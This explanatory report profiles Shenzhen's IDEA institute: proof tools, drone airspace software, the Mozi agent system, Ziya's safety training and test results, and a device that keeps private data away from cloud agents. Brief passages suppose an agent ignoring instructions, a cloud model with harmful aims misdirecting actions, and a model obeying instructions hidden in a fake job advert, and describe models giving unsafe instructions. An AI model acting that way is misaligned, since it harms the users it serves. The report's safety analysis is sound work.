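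The other protection is mathematical proof, which covers all of a program's possible inputs, while ordinary tests cover only some. The developer writes down what must be true of the result, and an AI helps to write the proof. A separate tool then checks the proof, so a mistaken one should fail even if it looks convincing. IDEA's team also verifies the final machine-level code, because a faulty compiler could introduce errors into a correct program.

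When MoonBit (2026) introduced proofs in April, its example was a function that returns the absolute value of a number, with the condition that the result is never negative. The checker assumed that integers could be of any size, but a standard 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, and the usual function returns it still negative, so the proof would not hold for a program that uses 32-bit integers. The team promised an option for 32-bit numbers in a later version.

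This is a practical problem. To show why proofs are useful, 新浪网 cites a bug in Java's standard search function that went unnoticed for nearly ten years. The bug occurred when a number grew too large for its 32 bits, and a proof under the April assumption would miss it.

### Managing drones over a city

IDEA has a separate branch, headed by Li Shipeng, for the low-altitude economy, the Chinese policy term for business built on drones and other low-flying aircraft. At the 2026 conference, the branch released its sixth white paper on the subject and what it called an operating system for "spatiotemporal computing".

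IDEA defines this as computing that takes account of where an object is, what state it is in, when it will act, what space or other resources it may occupy, and whether it has permission. Its central rule, the "no-conflict principle", is that an action must not conflict with the physical world or the regulations. For example, a delivery drone may have enough battery for a route with no buildings in the way, but if another operator has reserved part of that airspace for the same time, the drone has to wait or go round. Checking both conditions in one system makes sense because a detour that solves the legal problem may create a physical one, such as a flat battery.

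Shum said the team was designing for ten million flights a day, or nearly 7,000 take-offs a minute, in a city like Shenzhen, with 100,000 to one million aircraft connected at once. At this scale, human controllers could not approve flights one by one, and rival companies would need common rules for sharing airspace.

The trials are still far smaller. In Dapeng, a coastal district of Shenzhen, several drones fly regularly over a test site. The software overlays a full-size digital copy of central Futian's buildings on the site, so the drones fly over open ground but have to steer round virtual towers. Each drone reports its position once a second, and the control centre can order it to turn away. The signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel there and back, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 15 metres between reports.

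Using virtual towers is a sensible way to test routes without endangering anyone, and the team can also simulate storms and lost connections. But virtual towers do not create gusts or block satellite signals, so the trials test the planning software better than they test flight between real buildings. The team and China Unicom are building a second test network in Yantian, another district, and expect to open it by the end of 2026. IDEA hopes to use the same framework in warehouses and factories, where robots and people also share space.

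### Mozi: agents for drug discovery

Developing a drug means choosing a protein to target, finding molecules that act on it and then improving the best ones. Each stage depends on the one before, so if an AI agent picks the wrong form of a protein at the start, all its later calculations are useless. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake.

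*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system designed to limit what its AI agents can do. A supervisor agent divides a request into steps and assigns them to worker agents. After each step, it decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. The software removes tools that a worker does not need, so the agent that searches the literature cannot start a computationally intensive simulation. Long jobs follow fixed workflows. For example, a protein structure must be properly prepared before the system tests molecules against it. A human scientist must review the work at the most uncertain points.

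Removing a tool is safer than telling an agent not to use it, because the agent could ignore the instruction. The claim that Mozi can "completely mitigate" the build-up of errors is overstated, since a fixed workflow also carries forward any wrong choice the reviewer misses. Cao and colleagues report that Mozi coordinated tools more accurately than earlier systems on PharmaBench, a benchmark for biomedical agents. The drug candidates in their case studies are computer predictions, not laboratory results.

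Mozi 2.0, released at the November conference, adds an agent that proposes and compares scientific models. In a project with the Chinese drug company Nhwa (恩华药业), the team took one day to build a model of how a long-acting drug releases its dose over 28 to 30 days. Mozi 2.0 also adds BioKinema, which predicts how a protein and a drug move together.

### BioKinema: speed and accuracy

Two drugs may fit the same protein equally well, but one may leave it much sooner. To study this, chemists simulate the forces on every atom in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. BioKinema, software from IDEA's team, skips most of these steps by predicting widely spaced snapshots and, if needed, filling in the movement between them. The snapshots are two nanoseconds apart by default, according to the team's code page, IDEA-XL's *BioKinema*. A conventional simulation would need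 around two million steps to cover that interval. The team built the software on Protenix, a program from ByteDance, and has published the trained weights.

At the conference, IDEA said that BioKinema had done a 22-hour simulation in under a minute, more than a thousand times faster. 智东西 reported no figure for how closely the result matched the slower method's. *Physically Grounded Generative Modeling of All-Atom Biomolecular Dynamics* (Feng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls BioKinema's predictions "dynamically accurate" in its abstract, also without a number.

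*BioMD* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for an earlier model by the same team, which uses the same two-stage method. The team held back 36 pairs of proteins and drug-like molecules from training, then used the model to predict how each molecule leaves its protein. It found a valid way out in 70.9% of cases at the first attempt and 97.1% within ten attempts. In one example it took less than ten seconds, compared with about an hour for a conventional method. It found both routes that the simulations had found, plus a third. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

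The 97.1% comes from the version of BioMD that most often got the molecule out. Its average error along the path was 0.71 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), slightly worse than the 0.65 for a baseline in which nothing moved. It also often placed atoms of the molecule and the protein too close together. A second version had a smaller error, 0.56, and almost no such collisions, but it got the molecule out in only 56.8% of cases on the first attempt and 79.4% within ten. A chemist could use the first version to look for possible exits, but would still need a conventional simulation to check them.

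## What IDEA has said and done about AI safety and governance, 2021 to 2026

Mozi withholds tools from its agents, and MoonBit stops a script from opening files that its permissions don't cover. Both are security engineering, which limits what software can do regardless of what the model behind it produces. IDEA has also trained a chat model to give safer answers, and Shum and his staff have made public statements about AI ethics. Security engineering, safety training and public statements each need separate evidence, because a statement of principles doesn't stop a model from answering a dangerous question, and a model that refuses such questions can still leak a password.

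### What Shum brought from Microsoft

Shum was speaking publicly about AI ethics well before he founded IDEA. On 17 January 2018 Microsoft released *The Future Computed*, a book about AI's effects on society. In a blog post with the same title, Shum and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, explained that they had written the foreword and their teams had written the contents (Smith and Shum, 2018). They listed six principles for developing AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. They called for changes in the law, but also argued that the companies and countries that embrace AI quickly will do best.

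Sources differ on Shum's part in Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, wrote as Microsoft's chief executive that "Harry and Brad Smith have established" the committee. *Aether Committee*, a page on the website of the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, says Horvitz and Smith founded it in 2016, names Horvitz as its chair and does not mention Shum. Both accounts could be right. Shum ran Microsoft Research, where Horvitz was a director, so he may have backed the committee while Horvitz led its work. Nadella's email is good evidence that Shum helped create Aether, but not that he shaped its decisions.

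Aether drafted principles, and in 2017 one of its working groups also proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, which Microsoft would have to review before release. A product counted as sensitive if it was likely to injure someone, affect a person's legal position or access to things like jobs and credit, or restrict human rights. According to *Aether Committee*, these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others.

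In March 2019 Shum told a conference in San Francisco that Microsoft would soon add an AI ethics review to its pre-release product checks, alongside privacy, security and accessibility. Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019) quotes him saying companies "need to engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology."

Shum therefore already had experience with a set of principles and a formal review process when he came to IDEA. IDEA's model card for Ziya does not describe any such review before the model's release.

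### One paragraph on ethics

The Fengshenbang 1.0 paper of September 2022 has a single paragraph on ethics. In it, Zhang and colleagues noted that companies and research institutions were already using the models, with unpredictable effects on people. They listed bias in the models and in labelled data, possible environmental impact, and misuse of the open-source software. They promised "a detailed study in the next version of the report" and encouraged developers to debate how to use the models, hoping this would reduce misconduct.

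There is no sign that the study was published. When CCNL released Ziya in May 2023, it still cited version 1.0 as the project's paper. The launch text that was still on IDEA-CCNL's Hugging Face page in June 2026 does not mention ethics. The 2022 paper also argued that future benchmarks should cover ethical and social problems, but Fengshenbang's own benchmark hardly got started.

Chinese developers fairly often discussed ethics or governance when they presented large models. Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 such models from 2020 to 2022 in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They found that the papers or announcements for 12 of the models discussed ethics or governance. This contradicted a common Western belief that Chinese AI researchers ignored these issues, though Ding and Xiao warned against taking the statements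 at face value.

The sample includes one IDEA model, the first Taiyi version of Stable Diffusion. Ding and Xiao don't identify all 12 projects, so it is unclear whether Taiyi is one of them. For Taiyi, they cite the model's Hugging Face page rather than the Fengshenbang paper, so they may not have counted the ethics paragraph.

Some of the other projects went further than CCNL. Alibaba's M6-10T team tried to remove hate speech and pornography from the training data, but admitted that some would remain. The server company Inspur published examples of sexist text that its Yuan 1.0 model had produced, and asked people who wanted to use the model to state their background and how they planned to use it. CCNL released most of its early models under Apache 2.0, so anyone could download them without explaining why. Openness was the purpose of Fengshenbang, but it left CCNL with few ways to prevent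 misuse besides encouragement.

### How human feedback shaped Ziya

CCNL did more about safety when it trained Ziya. After pre-training, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers). According to the Hugging Face model card, these were roughly two million general instructions, two million translations, 500,000 reasoning problems, 500,000 conversations and 300,000 programming tasks. Some may have shown the model how to refuse a harmful request, but CCNL lists no category for refusals.

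In the next stage, people ranked several answers to the same prompt, which is usually easier than writing a perfect answer. CCNL then trained a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. IDEA-CCNL has published a reward model from the same series, *Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward*, which it trained on 40,190 rankings that the team labelled itself and 3,600 from outside collections. This may not be the one CCNL used for Ziya.

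One of the card's examples asks for a kind of air pollution. The reward model scored four answers:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete answer about exhaust fumes from burning fossil fuels | 0.76 |
| The same answer, but with "sulphur dioxide" four times in a row | −1.36 |
| The same answer, cut off in the middle of a sentence | −1.82 |
| An answer about water pollution | −2.99 |

The order is sensible, with the off-topic answer last. But the three bad answers are useless rather than dangerous, so the example doesn't show whether the reward model would mark down clear instructions for a crime. CCNL acknowledged that the model was poor at judging facts. Its scores were also hard to compare across different kinds of prompt, so a correct mathematics answer and an equally good piece of writing might score very differently.

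CCNL then used the reward model to train Ziya. Ziya generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted Ziya's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits the size of each adjustment because a large one could ruin the model. Each training run used more than 100,000 samples. CCNL did not limit answer length, so that the reward model could score long texts properly.

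CCNL added other methods to speed up the training and make up for PPO's weaknesses. It trained Ziya on answers paired with feedback, and it also used ratings from another AI and rewards based on fixed rules. CCNL said it aimed to help Ziya understand what users wanted and to reduce invented facts and unsafe answers. The card does not list the rules or the AI rater's instructions, so readers cannot tell how much of this training concerned safety.

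### Ziya's split result on safety

An outside test from July 2023 suggests that the training did not make Ziya safe enough. *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University, tested ten models that could handle Chinese. The team asked paid workers to provoke an early version of ChatPLUG, Alibaba's chatbot, into unsafe answers, then put 1,300 questions that had worked to all ten models. Three trained annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided.

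Ziya gave safe answers 77.8% of the time and came eighth. ChatGPT scored 96.9%, so Ziya gave unsafe answers about seven times as often. The two models ranked below Ziya had no training on human feedback, and the last had no fine-tuning either. The researchers wrote that they were "very surprised" and concluded that Ziya was too helpful and would offer suggestions even for illegal requests.

Alibaba had an interest in the outcome because two of the ten models were versions of its ChatPLUG model. However, ChatPLUG had already failed on these questions, which if anything put Alibaba's models at a disadvantage.

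The same study also had a multiple-choice test, in which each model saw a question with one safe and one unsafe answer and had to choose. Here Ziya did very well:

| Model | Safe answers when writing freely (%) | Correct choices on safety questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.9 | 93.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B | 95.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | 93.0 | 82.4 |
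| MOSS | 88.9 | 38.1 |
| Ziya v1 | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| Ziya v1.1 | not tested | 92.7 |

Ziya usually identified unsafe answers but often wrote them itself. MOSS, a model from Fudan University, did worse than chance at identifying them, but nearly nine in ten of its own answers were safe. The two tests measure different abilities, and the test of written answers is closer to what a chatbot's users would experience.

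Ziya's high rank on multiple choice is also partly due to its tendency to answer where some other models refused. The main scores count a refusal as an error. With refusals excluded, the larger Chinese-Alpaca-Plus model scores 94.2%, ahead of Ziya v1's 91.8%. The same tendency to answer probably hurt Ziya when people asked for something illegal.

Further multiple-choice questions tested "responsibility", which the team defined as offering positive guidance and considering the effect on society. Ziya v1 scored 84.8% and ChatGPT 92.8%. These questions measure safety less directly. In the team's example, an answer saying that children of divorced parents may be more prone to depression counts as safe but irresponsible, while a more reassuring answer counts as responsible. The first answer is arguably franker, so the score partly reflects a preferred tone.

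Other researchers also found that a model could choose a safe answer from a list but write an unsafe one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SC-Safety*, asked a commercial model whether it was appropriate to experiment on people by chilling the body or heart to −40°C. The model chose "controversial" from a list of options, and the testers accepted that answer as safe. They then asked how to cool a person's ankle to −20°C for half an hour, and the model gave them instructions.

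The CValues researchers thought that other models had scored well because their developers had included safety examples in fine-tuning. CCNL lists none for Ziya, which may explain the model's result. IDEA-CCNL reported in *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1* that it had improved safety by changing the proportions of the fine-tuning data and using a better reinforcement learning strategy. The new version's multiple-choice scores rose by about three and a half points on both safety and responsibility. But the first version already did well on multiple choice, and the changes may not have improved the written answers, which most needed improvement. The annotators did not rate v1.1's written answers.

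### Shum on access to the best models

At the IDEA Conference on 24 November 2026, Shum talked about who can use the most advanced AI. According to 智东西, he was struck by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's view that the AI world is "folded". About a billion people have used large models and some 20 million have used them for work such as mathematics and programming, but perhaps only 5,000 have access to the most advanced ones. Shum said that he and his audience might not be among the 5,000.

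Karpathy's figure of 5,000 is a rough guess. If it is roughly right, it matters for governance, because few people outside the leading companies can test the strongest models or warn the public about them. In 智东西's report of his 2026 speech, Shum did not draw that conclusion or propose regulation or wider access. He encouraged researchers to look for new opportunities in basic software, including programming languages and secure computing. The speech, as reported, was mainly about what engineers could build, whereas in 2018 he and Smith had written about ethical principles and changes in the law.

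### The Secure Harness Portal

IDEA's own example of secure computing at the conference was the Secure Harness Portal, a prototype device for people who use AI agents. A harness is software that surrounds a model and plans tasks, calls tools and checks results. The model usually runs in a company's data centre, so an agent that does someone's paperwork may send a lot of private information there. The Portal moves part of the harness to hardware the user controls.

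The Portal protects the user in two ways. Before a document goes to the cloud, a small model on the device removes sensitive information that the task does not require. If a user uploads a medical record, for example, it might remove the identity number but keep the test results. The device also operates tools such as the browser or phone itself and stores important passwords locally, so the cloud model never needs to see them. The prototype has three main chips, and its parts cost less than 1,000 yuan. A finished product would cost more, but ordinary users could probably afford one.

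智东西 gives the example of using an agent to apply for a job. The agent has to read and edit the applicant's CV, search for vacancies and submit the CV through a browser. Along the way, the applicant's phone number, identity number and work history may pass through several outside services.

With the Portal, the device would remove the phone and identity numbers from the CV and send the rest to the cloud model, which would improve the wording and suggest vacancies. The device would then restore the removed details, log in to the recruitment site with the stored password and submit the application. The employer would still receive the phone number, as it should, but the company running the model would not.

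The work history is harder to protect. The cloud model can't improve a description of someone's last job without reading it, and a list of employers and dates may be enough to identify a person. The small model also has to judge what each task requires, because removing too little leaks private information and removing too much makes the cloud model's answer worse. 智东西 reported no error rate for the filter.

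The Portal also does not deal with an agent that does the wrong thing, since the protections IDEA presented were for data and passwords. The cloud model still decides much of what happens, and the device carries it out. A model with harmful aims could tell the browser to send the CV to a fraudster, or to apply for jobs the applicant never wanted. It would not need the password, because the Portal would already have logged in. A model without harmful aims could cause the same damage if it followed instructions hidden in a fake job advertisement. The local hardware would be a good place to block such actions or ask the user to confirm them, much as IDEA's drone system checks a flight against the rules.

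Businesses in China have begun to worry about this second kind of risk. In *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速*, a July 2026 report on the state news agency's website, 新华网, an executive at the hotel robot maker Yunji said that customers used to ask mainly about data leaks, but had started to ask why an AI made a decision and whether they could trace what went wrong. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, warned in the same report that a fault in an agent's model, data, tools, permissions or business process could set off failures elsewhere. The Portal reduces the danger from leaked data and passwords. To answer Yunji's customers, it would also need to record each action and the reason for it.
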